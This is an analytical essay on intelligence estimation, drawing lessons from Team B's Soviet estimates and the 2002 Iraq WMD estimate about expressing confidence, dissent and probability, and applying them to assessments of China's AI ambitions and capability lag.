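Team B wrote that the Soviets would probably build the Backfire in large numbers, "with perhaps 500 aircraft off the line by early 1984". Cahn puts the number they had that year at 235. Team B's figure would include aircraft that had been built but later crashed, and Cahn's would not, but losses could hardly account for more than half the total.

Missile accuracy mattered more, because it determined whether the Soviet Union could destroy American missiles in their underground silos. Analysts measure it by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) compared the American estimates with the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee.

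| Soviet missiles with several separately aimed warheads | American estimate of CEP | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| First generation, deployed from 1974 | 470 metres before Team B; about 400 metres after | 650–700 metres |
| Improved versions, tested from 1977 | 220–280 metres | 350–430 metres |

The agencies had already overestimated the accuracy of the first missiles, and their estimates moved further from the truth after the outside challenge. They were mostly responsible for the mistake about the improved versions, which they took for a new generation of missiles that they had not expected until the 1980s. The Soviets did not deploy missiles with a CEP of 220 metres until 1988.

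An error of 150 metres may sound small, but accuracy has a large effect on the result. If a warhead destroys any silo within a distance L of where it lands, its chance of success is

1 − 0.5^((L / CEP)²).

In 1981 the agencies expected that by the mid-1980s the Soviet Union could destroy about 90% of American missile silos by aiming two warheads at each. If that forecast assumed a CEP of 250 metres, the same warheads with a CEP of 400 metres would have destroyed about 59%. In a fuller calculation that also uses the real numbers and explosive power of the warheads, Podvig finds that the Soviet force in 1991 had barely reached the capability that the agencies had credited it with ten years earlier. The "window of vulnerability", the supposed period in the early 1980s when American missiles would be open to a Soviet first strike, did not exist.

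Some of Team B's scarier material came from George Keegan, one of the experts who briefed the team. He was an Air Force intelligence officer who had once claimed that Soviet missiles were in monasteries. According to Cahn, a site that Keegan believed was used to test particle-beam weapons was used to test nuclear-powered rocket engines.

Soviet leaders may have wanted weapons they failed to get, so Podvig looked at where the money went. The Soviets spent heavily on making their missiles able to launch after a nuclear attack, on mobile launchers and on early-warning radars, all of which a country needs if it plans to strike back. A first strike requires accurate missiles, and the Soviets developed a guided warhead that would have made theirs much more accurate but did not deploy it. Their plans from around 1970 called for 6,200 to 6,500 warheads on long-range missiles by the early 1980s and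 no increase after that, while American analysts predicted about 10,000 by 1988.

These choices are better evidence than speeches because each one cost money and ruled out another. However, Podvig's documents are mostly about weapons programmes, so they show what planners prepared for more clearly than what the leadership might have attempted in a crisis. Podvig does not call the build-up benign, but he attributes it mainly to the inertia of the Soviet arms industry, which neither Team A nor Team B had made central to its account.

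### The case that the CIA had been complacent

Team B's defenders start from the estimates of the 1960s, which had been too low. In a separate statement attached to the Senate report, Senator Malcolm Wallop wrote that the agencies first judged that the Soviets would not try to match the number of American missiles. When the Soviets came close, the agencies thought they were unlikely to go much beyond that number, and when the Soviets did, the agencies thought they would not seek decisive superiority. On this account, Team A had also been reinterpreting contrary evidence to fit its theory.

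Other facts supported the critics. In the mid-1970s the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet military spending from 6–8% of national output to 11–13%. Pipes quotes the advisory board's executive secretary as saying that an internal CIA study of ten years of estimates was so damning that Bush had no choice but to accept the experiment.

The most useful verdict is CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), a draft review that the intelligence community's own staff wrote weeks after the exercise. The reviewers examined the estimates since 1960 and upheld the charge of mirror-imaging, finding that analysts had wrongly expected Moscow to settle for rough equality in missiles and had neglected Soviet military writings that suggested otherwise. They rejected the idea that the agencies had slanted their work to protect détente, because the low forecasts of the late 1960s were based on ordinary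 evidence about production and research. But they were just as critical of Team B, whose alternative view they called "asserted, not documented".

The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted parts of the report and argued that some of the same faults still distort American assessments of adversaries.

The defenders are right that outsiders helped to expose a blind spot at the agencies. That doesn't make the outsiders' own answer correct. An analyst's poor grounds for thinking a rival is moderate are not evidence that the rival wants to rule the world.

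Accounts also differ on how much the exercise changed the official view. Pipes recalls that Team A's final version agreed with his team "in all essential points", while the Senate committee denied that the challenge had reversed the estimate. Podvig cites the next year's estimate, which described the Soviet goal as the ability to "fight, survive, and win" a nuclear war.

### What makes a second team fair

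The Senate committee thought that outside review was a good idea badly carried out. The make-up of the objectives panel, it concluded, had "predetermined" the outcome. Its criticisms and those of the 1977 review suggest a better design:

| | Team B | A fairer second team |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can a good case be made that Soviet aims are worse than we thought? | What are the rival's aims, and how sure can we be? |
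| Members | People known to hold the gloomier view | People who disagree with each other, including some who find the official view too alarming |
| Opponents | Junior analysts against senior figures | People of similar standing on each side |
| Product | Largely a critique of old estimates | Forecasts of the same quantities as the first team, with dates |
| Support | Assertions with few references | A source for each claim, and a result that would refute it |

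Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the one-sided membership. He argued that the purpose was to find out why the estimates had been too low, so it made sense to pick people who disagreed with them. A similar exercise in 1962 might have used analysts who had doubted the missile gap. He had a point, because a committee that represents every opinion may produce a bland compromise, and an advocate can find weaknesses that a neutral panel would miss.

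But a court that hears a prosecutor also hears a defence lawyer, and the judge has not already chosen a side. Team B had no counterpart arguing the other side, and the board that received its findings had called for the exercise because it thought the estimates too mild. Wallop's own remedy was separate teams, each making the best case it could. That would work if at least one team argued for less alarm and readers treated every paper as one side's argument. Agreement within a team would then carry little weight, since its members had been chosen because they agreed.

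A fair procedure can still produce a wrong answer. The Senate committee praised the two technical panels for genuinely exchanging views with the agencies, yet the challenge on missile accuracy moved the official figure in the wrong direction. The committee had decided not to judge which side's estimates were correct, and Wallop objected that nobody can grade an estimate without asking whether it was true. Soviet records were unavailable in 1978, but a second team on AI can expect to learn much sooner whether it was right if it makes forecasts about models that companies will release within the year.

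### Is China racing to build AGI?

The claim that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is about intentions, and "China" could mean its companies or its government. The evidence that companies are pursuing AGI is fairly strong. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that AGI was the company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that pursuing it was his company's first aim. Company leaders say such things partly to attract staff and money, but their models have improved at a pace consistent with that goal.

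Rapid progress is much weaker evidence of what the government intends. China's models would be getting better whether Beijing wanted AGI or just good software for its factories and hospitals, because both goals require better models.

Chinese official documents show strong interest in AI, mostly in using it. The AI Plus initiative, which the State Council launched in August 2025, targets more than 70% penetration of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Remler (2026) notes in *Red Lines*, a report for CNAS, that the 15th Five-Year Plan prioritizes the initiative and places AI first among "frontier technologies", ahead of quantum computing and fusion. Neither the initiative nor the plan sets a date for building AGI.

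Translation can also make a rival's intentions hard to judge. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean AGI in the Silicon Valley sense, or general-purpose AI such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. Team B made a similar translation mistake when it cited an eighteenth-century Russian manual as a "science of conquest" to show that Russian military thought was offensive. Cahn points out that the title means "the science of winning", which every army studies.

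A government's actions reveal more about its intentions than its statements do, especially when it gives something up by acting. China's advanced chips belong to many competing companies, and there is no public sign that the state has pooled them for one project. The Cipher Brief reports that after Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing quietly steered its large technology firms away from them to help domestic chipmakers. If Beijing believed that AGI was close and that the first country to reach it would dominate the world, it would probably have let those firms buy the chips. The decision makes more sense if Beijing is planning for a long contest and wants to stop depending on American suppliers.

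Spending supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Alibaba's February 2025 plan was to invest 380 billion yuan over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta spent an average of more than $75 billion each in 2025. But export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, so low spending may reflect a lack of chips more than a lack of ambition. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise attributes Chinese developers' focus on other kinds of progress partly to constraints on the industry and partly to Beijing's policy.

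Mirror-imaging can also mislead analysts here, this time by exaggerating the threat. Rendall and colleagues recall that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. People who believe that AGI would decide the contest between the two countries can easily assume that Beijing believes it too. They may be right, but American enthusiasm for AGI is not evidence of what Beijing believes.

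The public evidence suggests that several Chinese companies want to build AGI, and that the government wants to lead in AI and spread it through the economy. It does not show a state crash programme. This judgement deserves only moderate confidence, because a secret project is physically feasible and leaders can change their minds. An American breakthrough or crash programme could persuade Beijing to start the race that Washington believes is already under way.

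### What would change the judgement

To avoid relying on a theory that could explain any evidence, an assessor can write down in advance which observations would count against it. The assessor also needs to write an innocent explanation beside each observation.

| Observation | Why it would suggest a state race to AGI | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The state takes chips from several companies for one training project | It would sacrifice commercial services for a single goal | A military or scientific project with another purpose |
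| Beijing tells companies to buy as many foreign chips as they can | It would put speed ahead of self-reliance | Domestic factories have fallen behind schedule |
| The leading companies all stop releasing their weights at about the same time | The state may be keeping advances secret | Worry about misuse, or a wish to charge customers |
| Senior researchers from rival firms stop publishing and move to one institute | A central project would need them | An ordinary merger |
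| A central budget names AGI and gives a date | It would commit money and officials' careers | Ministries relabelling existing work to win funds |

The first two changes would be the strongest evidence, because Beijing would have to give up something it now seems to value. Two or three of these changes together would be stronger evidence than any one alone, unless they shared an innocent cause.

Other observations should lower the estimate, including China's continued refusal to buy foreign chips, continued open releases by its best laboratories, and its acceptance of limits on large training runs that inspectors could check. An analyst who would explain away every one of these as deception no longer has a testable claim.

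### Does it matter how far behind China is?

Remler argues that Washington pays too much attention to who is ahead. A Chinese system that can run a cyberattack by itself, or help a government suppress dissent, is dangerous even if an American system is better. Watching the gap, he writes, "breeds complacency when the U.S. lead grows and defeatism when the gap narrows". He wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. By June 2026 it had published three, all weeks or months late.

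The argument is strongest for open-weight models and hacking. Someone who downloads a model that can break into a hospital's network doesn't need the best model in the world. For this kind of harm, it matters more that Kimi K3 completed UK AISI's simulated attack in one of ten attempts than that American models did so more often. Absolute capability is also easier to check, since testers can define a task and see whether a model completes it.

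How a rival's AI compares with its opponent's still matters wherever the two sides use AI against each other. If defenders have a better model and use it to repair their software first, an attack that would have worked last year may fail. An assessor should therefore ask what the rival's model can do, and then what it can do against a target with the best available defence.

Absolute measures can also inflate a threat if the writer leaves out probability. Remler writes that the gravest risks come from the nature of China's political system, in which the law obliges every company to assist the intelligence services. Readers can confirm that those laws exist, but the power to compel companies is a capability and doesn't show which orders Beijing will give. If the danger follows from the nature of the regime, nothing the regime does could count as evidence against it. Team B's assessment of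 Moscow had the same problem.

### How long armed forces take to absorb AI

A contributor to The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months in AI models means little to armed forces, because they need years to turn AI into an advantage in battle. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official quoted in the article, says that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever has better data, deploys faster and connects the models to command systems. He says the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is turning prototypes into tools that soldiers trust.

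American experience supports this. The Pentagon can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so the armed forces can't build them into weapons or field equipment. An enemy would also try to cut the connection early in a war. In March 2026 the US Army announced a project for AI that works without reliable communications, but it was still at an early stage when the article appeared.

The same article then claims that China "can put its tech sector to work for its military tomorrow", while the United States has to pass a law first. This counts delay only for the United States. Chinese soldiers also need clean data, secure equipment, training and reasons to trust a new system, and the legal power to give companies orders doesn't provide these. Remler, who is not dovish, accepts that "practical friction" slows the Chinese military's adoption of civilian technology.

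Evidence of military use should come from procurement, exercises and units in the field. The article's most specific example, taken from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, is DeepSeek's role in modernising the Chinese military's healthcare system. That shows the armed forces are adopting a commercial model, but not that the model helps them choose targets. The article also cites Chinese work on autonomous drones and swarms, but a drone programme can advance quickly without a leading language model, so its progress is poor evidence about the effect of frontier AI.

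How long adoption takes depends on the use. A hacking unit can try a new model within days, because it already works on computers and can tolerate failures. A navy that wants AI to help command ships has to test it, rewrite its procedures and retrain its officers. A lag of a few months could therefore matter in cyber operations but hardly at all at sea.

The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its annual threat assessment on 18 March 2026. According to The Cipher Brief's summary, the intelligence agencies called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and judged that it aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. They also reported that AI had already influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent wars.

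These are three separate judgements. The first is about capability, and it could be true even if China is behind. The second is about an aim, and it matches the goal Beijing published in 2017, although wanting to lead in AI is different from racing to AGI. The third is about military effect in recent conflicts generally, so it is not evidence that China's forces have achieved the same. Someone who treats the three as one could tell Congress that American intelligence expects China to win wars with AI by 2030, but none of them supports that claim.

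## Stating confidence and dissent: the lessons of Iraq's missing weapons

Readers often turn several cautious judgements into one alarming claim, and analysts sometimes do so themselves. Both happened with the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq. In it, the American agencies wrote that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons", and most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the March 2003 invasion, search teams found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

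Senators had asked for the estimate in September 2002, while Congress was debating war. The agencies wrote it in about three weeks, although such papers normally take months. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), officials assembled the text from older papers, circulated a draft on 23 September and printed the final version on 1 October. They asked no outside experts to review it, and one senior official told the committee that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus". The committee thought the haste had let some errors through, but did not blame it for the main ones.

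### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminium alloy. UN resolutions banned the purchase because such tubes can serve as rotors in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it for bombs. On 10 April the CIA reported that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program".

The next day analysts at the Energy Department, which has the government's main nuclear expertise, wrote that another use was more likely. Within a month they had found that Iraq had for years made the bodies of 81-millimetre artillery rockets from tubes like these.

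| | Tubes Iraq wanted in 2001 | Iraq's rocket tubes | Zippe centrifuge | Beams centrifuge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | 332 mm | about 900 mm |
| Inner diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.4 mm | 74.2 mm | 69.9 mm |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 1 mm | 3.2 mm |
| Material | 7075-T6 aluminium | 7075-T6 aluminium | a different aluminium alloy | a different aluminium alloy |

The tubes Iraq ordered matched the rocket in every specification. But in July 2001 CIA analysts wrote that the tubes' dimensions "match" a 1950s centrifuge by the engineer Gernot Zippe, although only the inner diameter came close. For the length and wall thickness, the estimate cited a different centrifuge, by the American Jesse Beams, which the Energy Department said nobody had used in a working enrichment plant. When the department's analysts asked which design Iraq would build, the CIA's analyst answered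 that the Iraqis were "tricky".

The CIA also argued that Iraq's use of front companies in several countries suggested it was hiding a nuclear programme. But sanctions barred Iraq from importing any military goods, so it would have hidden a purchase of rocket parts too. The CIA had a stronger argument in that Iraq wanted the tubes made more precisely than rockets usually require. The committee accepted this, but found several equally likely reasons for it.

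A reader in 2002 also had some excuse for believing the CIA, because the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which was responsible for assessing such rockets, supported it. The center's experts wrongly said the alloy was unusual for rocket bodies. Their analyst did not know that Iraq had bought 160,000 of these tubes in 1989 for the same rocket.

Between July 2001 and July 2002 the CIA issued at least nine more papers on the tubes without adding new evidence for its view. Most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts elsewhere could not object. The CIA also tested the tubes without inviting the Energy Department because, a CIA analyst told the committee, "we were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". George Tenet, who headed both the CIA and the wider intelligence community, testified that he did not learn of the disagreement until mid-September 2002, almost a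 year and a half after it began.

The final estimate recorded the dissents. The Energy Department thought the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, though it agreed, for other reasons, that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both claims and wrote that Iraq's activities did not "add up to a compelling case".

But the key judgements began with what "most agencies" believed, which poorly described the disagreement. Four agencies took the nuclear view of the tubes, but two of them collect intercepted messages and satellite images and did not analyse evidence from all sources. The four agencies that did were evenly split. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency took the nuclear view, while the Energy and State Departments, including the nuclear specialists, dissented.

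The dispute over the tubes mattered because the nuclear judgement "hinged chiefly" on them, according to the March 2005 report of the presidential commission led by the former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman. OnTheIssues' *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs* (2005) reprints the passage. The other evidence was also weak. The estimate said that many people at a new magnet factory had worked on Iraq's old centrifuge programme, but its drafters later admitted to the Senate committee that this was a mistake.

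### Curveball

The claim about biological weapons depended mainly on one man, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who told German intelligence that he had helped build mobile plants for making biological agents. American analysts received his reports second-hand and could not question him.

In December 2000, US intelligence analysts wrote that they could not confirm whether Iraq had produced biological agents, that a single source suggested it had, and that his information was "unconfirmed". In the key judgements of October 2002, which the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces, the same claim reads "Baghdad has mobile facilities", with no mention that it came mainly from one source.

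The Robb-Silberman commission found that the Defense Department's human intelligence service had not tried to validate Curveball's reports. Drumheller and Monaghan, one of them a former senior CIA officer, quote its finding that signs of trouble appeared well before the estimate and that analysts discounted them. The early signs suggested unstable behaviour more than lying. They did not prove his story false, but they were a reason to warn the estimate's readers. The CIA knew of doubts about Curveball that it did not share with most biological weapons analysts at other agencies.

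The smallpox estimates show how a caveat can disappear while the probability stays the same. In December 2001 analysts put the chance that smallpox was part of Iraq's weapons programme at about even, and rated the quality of their information "poor". In the 2002 key judgements they again wrote that chances were even, but left out the rating. Readers needed it because an even chance may reflect good evidence about Iraq or only the analysts' lack of knowledge.

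### Three "likelies" can make an "unlikely"

The Senate committee used the word "layering" for building one judgement on another without carrying the doubts forward. Its clearest example concerns chemical weapons:

1. Analysts saw a particular type of tanker truck and took it as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity.
2. From the trucks, they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002.
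3. Largely from those movements, they judged that Iraq had restarted production and had stockpiled up to 500 tonnes of chemical agents, much of it in the past year.

Suppose each step had a 70% chance of being right, provided the step before it was right. The chance that the whole chain holds is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or about 34%.

Each step is likely, but at least one is probably wrong. Iraq could still have had a stockpile unrelated to the trucks, but then the trucks would not be evidence of it. Layering happens when an analyst treats an earlier "probably" as fact, and unlike worst-case stacking, it doesn't require anyone to choose an alarming value.

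Claims about Chinese AI can grow in the same way. An analyst might see a new data centre and infer that it holds smuggled chips, then infer from the chips that a company is training a giant model, and from the model that Beijing has a secret AGI programme. A reader needs to see how uncertain each step is, including the first.

### How the caveats disappeared

Three days after finishing the classified estimate, the intelligence agencies published a shorter paper for the public, CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). Its key judgements followed the classified ones closely, with these changes:

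| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological programme | "We judge that" all its main parts are active | All its main parts are active |
| Chemical stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes, "although we have little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminium tubes | The Energy Department disagrees with most agencies | "Some" specialists disagree |
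| Drones | Air Force intelligence doubts that their main purpose is to deliver biological weapons | "Most analysts" believe that this is their purpose |
| Attack on the United States | Probable if Iraq's rulers feared for their survival, or possibly for revenge | Iraq could deliver biological agents "potentially against the US Homeland" |

The official in charge told the Senate committee that he had removed "we" for reasons of style, since nobody had decided whose name the paper would carry. That may be true, but officials could have shown doubt in other ways, as they had in a similar 1998 paper with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests".

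The classified version of the 2002 paper reads "we assess that Saddam does not yet have nuclear weapons". The public version keeps the uncertainty in this reassuring sentence by stating that he "probably" does not have them. It also removes "we judge" from the sentence about the biological programme, but there it adds no word such as "probably".

Officials gave a better reason for not naming the dissenting agencies. They said that if Iraq learned that American experts believed the tubes were for rockets, it could use that as a cover story. But the secrecy also kept the public from knowing that the doubters included the government's nuclear experts. An agency that can't name its dissenters can still write that "specialists in this technology disagree".

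The classified version was also at fault. Its sentence "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" had no caveat, and a CIA analyst told the committee that it should have begun with "we assess". The State Department's view that reports of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious" ended up by accident in an annex about the tubes, so anyone who read only the key judgements would have missed it.

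Officials then went further than either document. On 16 March 2003 Vice President Dick Cheney said of Saddam Hussein, "We believe he has, in fact, reconstituted nuclear weapons", according to AlterNet's *We Told You So* (2005). The agencies had judged that Iraq was reconstituting a *programme* and had no weapon. Cheney later said he had misspoken.

Colin Powell, the secretary of state, had presented the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council that February. The Nation's *Bush Threw Us a 'Curveball'* cites the commission's finding that nobody had told Powell how unreliable Curveball was. A speaker can therefore repeat a claim in good faith after someone else has removed the warning about its source.

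### Why the errors all pointed the same way

The commission concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their judgements about Iraq's weapons, the Arms Control Association reported. Staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence instead tried to ignore what searchers found after the war and compared each judgement with the evidence analysts had at the time, which is the only comparison that can reveal inflation. By that test, most of the key judgements were overstated or unsupported, though the one about banned missiles was reasonable.

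The committee traced the errors to a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes. Managers told collectors to find out where the weapons were, not whether they existed. Analysts tended to assume that sources who said there were none were lying or ignorant. When UN inspectors returned in late 2002, they found 13,000 finished rockets made from the older tubes. The CIA responded with papers suggesting that Iraq was fooling the inspectors.

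Part of this presumption came from an earlier mistake in the opposite direction. After the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme had been further advanced than they thought. In the introduction to the 2002 estimate, they cited those "underestimates" as a reason to think they were again seeing only part of Iraq's weapons programmes. Their failure to detect the plot behind the September 2001 attacks probably added to the pressure not to miss anything.

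As a result, analysts warned that Iraq might have more weapons than they could see, but not that it might have fewer. They had good reasons to be suspicious, but few asked whether Iraq had destroyed its weapons and kept poor records, or was hiding something else.

Anyone surprised by DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 could overcorrect in the same way. Having once underrated Chinese developers is a good reason to find out which method failed and to widen the range of the next estimate, but not to add a few months of progress to every later estimate.

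### Did officials put pressure on the analysts?

Both official inquiries found no evidence that anyone had politicised the agencies' judgements. The Senate committee's staff interviewed more than 200 people and found nobody whom an official had pressured into changing a judgement about Iraq's weapons. It also cleared Cheney's visits to the CIA.

Critics answered that pressure can work without an order. The political scientist Joshua Rovner argues in *Fixing the Facts* (2011) that leaders who have committed themselves publicly have strong reasons to want intelligence that agrees with them, and can make this clear indirectly. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the shift between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. Slate's *The Big Idea* argues that the commission's finding on politicisation was absurd,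 citing the commission's own account of the tubes.

The inquiries provide the best evidence of subtler pressure. Carnegie Endowment (2005) cites an account near the end of the commission's chapter on Iraq of two CIA analysts who lost their posts for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability. A senior defence analyst told the Senate committee that people generally understood which assessments civilian leaders at the Pentagon would welcome, but he could not name one on Iraq that had changed as a result.

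The dates also count against political pressure as the main cause. The agencies raised their estimate of Iraq's biological programme in December 2000, before George W. Bush took office, and the CIA linked the tubes to centrifuges five months before the attacks of September 2001. The agencies began to sound more certain in the autumn of 2002, when the White House was publicly arguing for action. Political pressure is therefore a more plausible explanation for the lost caveats than for the original errors.

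Interviews are a poor way to settle the matter, because people may not notice, or want to admit, what influenced them. The inquiries also left gaps. The White House refused to show the Senate committee the president's daily intelligence briefs, and the commission wrote that it was "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence assessments", according to SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. When the committee finally reported on officials' public statements, its chairman, Jay Rockefeller, said the administration had "repeatedly presented intelligence as fact" when it was unsubstantiated or contradicted, as quoted in FAS's *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*.

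### The standards that followed

In 2004 Congress created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and required it to make someone responsible for standards of analysis. The result was Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* dates the rules to 2007, with a revision in January 2015 and another approval in June 2023. The current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) as later amended, contains nine standards for analysts' working methods. Five of them address failures in the Iraq estimate:

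| What analysts must do | What happened on Iraq |
|---|---|
| Describe how good their sources are, including access, motive and possible bias | The key judgements did not reveal how much depended on Curveball |
| Explain how likely something is and how confident they are in the basis for saying so | The even chance of smallpox lost its warning about poor information |
| Separate evidence from assumptions and judgements | The authors presented an assumption that Iraq was hiding its weapons as a finding |
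| Assess plausible alternatives | Nobody gave serious thought to the possibility that Iraq had disarmed |
| Explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones | Iraq "could have" biological weapons in earlier papers and "has" them in the key judgements |

The directive also assigns a range of probabilities to each term, so that "likely" means much the same to the writer and the reader:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
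|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Likelihood describes the event, while confidence describes the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. An analyst can have high confidence that a coin has an even chance of landing heads. Because readers easily confuse the two, the directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The Iraq estimate had combined them by listing, under "moderate confidence", the judgement that Iraq was "likely" to have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009.

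These terms are still coarse, since "likely" covers both a 56% chance and a 79% chance. An analyst who has a number should give it. Analysts also shouldn't hedge everything, because the directive tells them not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. The directive binds only the intelligence agencies, so a minister or a chief executive can still omit every caveat, but outsiders can adopt it voluntarily. AIPIO's *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020) brought together experts to compare how governments, companies and universities apply such standards.

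### Testing explanations against each other

Analysis of competing hypotheses is the best-known technique for taking alternatives seriously. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, set it out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists every plausible explanation, then all the important evidence, and judges how well each item fits each explanation. Evidence that fits all of them equally well does not help the analyst choose. The analyst then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it, and checks whether the conclusion depends on one or two doubtful items.

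For the aluminium tubes, the table might have looked like this:

| Evidence | If the tubes were for centrifuges | If they were for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq bought them secretly | Expected | Expected |
| Iraq wanted unusual precision | Expected | Somewhat surprising |
| The size and alloy matched an existing rocket | A coincidence | Expected |
| Iraq tested them under internal pressure | Not a known test for rotors | A normal test for rocket bodies |
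| Iraq wanted an anodised coating, which resists corrosion | Unnecessary | Normal, and older tubes had corroded outdoors |
| Iraq wanted 60,000 | Several times what a centrifuge plant would need | About six years of rocket production |

Secrecy, which had impressed the CIA, drops out of the argument. The rocket explanation has one awkward item and the centrifuge explanation has four.

The table is only as reliable as its entries, however. An analyst who trusted the Army's experts would have added a line saying that the alloy was wrong for rockets. The CIA also disputed several of these lines, arguing for example that Iraq habitually bought more than it needed. Counting lines can also mislead, because several may come from the same source.

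Experiments give only limited support for the technique. In a study by Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008), the technique reduced the tendency to favour evidence for one's first idea, but only among people with no experience of intelligence work. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not. Those trained in it skipped some steps, and the evidence that it reduced bias was mixed.

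In a related study in 2018, Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami found that analysts who used the technique were slightly less accurate than those who did not. But the average error fell by 61% when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged the answers of several analysts.

These studies were small and used artificial problems, so they don't show that the technique is useless. The table at least lets a critic see which evidence the argument depends on. But an assessor who wants a more accurate probability should ask several people to estimate it independently and average their estimates.

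### Rewriting an alarming sentence about Chinese AI

CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 is a useful example for part of this work. It qualifies several of its main findings with "probably". For each topic, it puts its overall assessment, CAISI's own results and the claims of the developer, Z.ai, in separate boxes, and it notes where Z.ai had published no results. It warns that its safeguard tests gave only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

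But they did not define "probably," and they gave only statistical margins of error, not an overall level of confidence. They also did not explain why the measured lag had fallen since their report in May.

Take an invented sentence of a familiar kind, and suppose that someone said it in July 2026: "China has caught up with America in AI and will overtake us within a year." An analyst who followed the directive might have written:

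The best released Chinese models are almost certainly less capable overall than the best released American ones, and probably trail by four to eight months. We have high confidence that a gap exists, because several groups of testers have measured it, but only moderate confidence in its size, which depends on the choice of tests. Z.ai places its GLM-5.2 close to the newest American models at coding, but CAISI scored it well below an older American model on a private test. CAISI's estimate of the overall lag has fallen from eight months to six since May, perhaps partly because the tests changed. We assume that no Chinese company is holding back a much stronger model. If one is, the true gap is smaller or may not exist. A Chinese model is unlikely to rank first on Artificial Analysis's index on 31 July 2027. We have low confidence in this forecast, because it depends on chip supplies and on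 models we can't see. We would raise the probability if a Chinese developer matched a new American model within a month of its release.

| Original wording | Problem | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "China" | Could mean the state, its companies or its best model | Names the best released models |
| "has caught up" | States as fact something the tests contradict | Gives a likelihood and the size of the gap |
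| "in AI" | Could mean spending, chips, use or test scores | Specifies overall capability in tests |
| "will overtake us" | Presents a forecast as certain | Says "unlikely", and states confidence separately |
| "within a year" | Has no agreed test | Names a date and an index |
| No source | The reader can't judge the evidence | Separates CAISI's results from Z.ai's claim |
| No assumptions | The reader can't see what might make it wrong | States the main assumption and what follows if it is false |
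| No history | The reader can't tell what has changed | Explains the move from eight months to six |

Other analysts could reasonably choose "very unlikely" for the forecast. The disagreement would then be about a probability, which events can help to test. The text also needs to include its date, because the lag has changed since July.

Politicians won't read out the whole paragraph, and the Iraq white paper shows that words such as "probably" can be lost when someone else shortens an assessment. The analyst should therefore write the short version too, and cut detail before cutting those words. This version, for example, is only six words longer than the original: "The best Chinese AI models are probably several months behind America's, and are unlikely to take the lead within a year."

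## Protecting assessors from political and commercial pressure

A carefully worded assessment does little good if an official can shelve it or replace its author. Officials and companies can apply pressure quietly, without telling an analyst what to write, and most of the ways they do this leave the report's text unchanged. The official inquiries into Iraq's weapons looked mainly for direct instructions from ministers, which is how people tend to picture politicisation.

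### How pressure reaches an assessor

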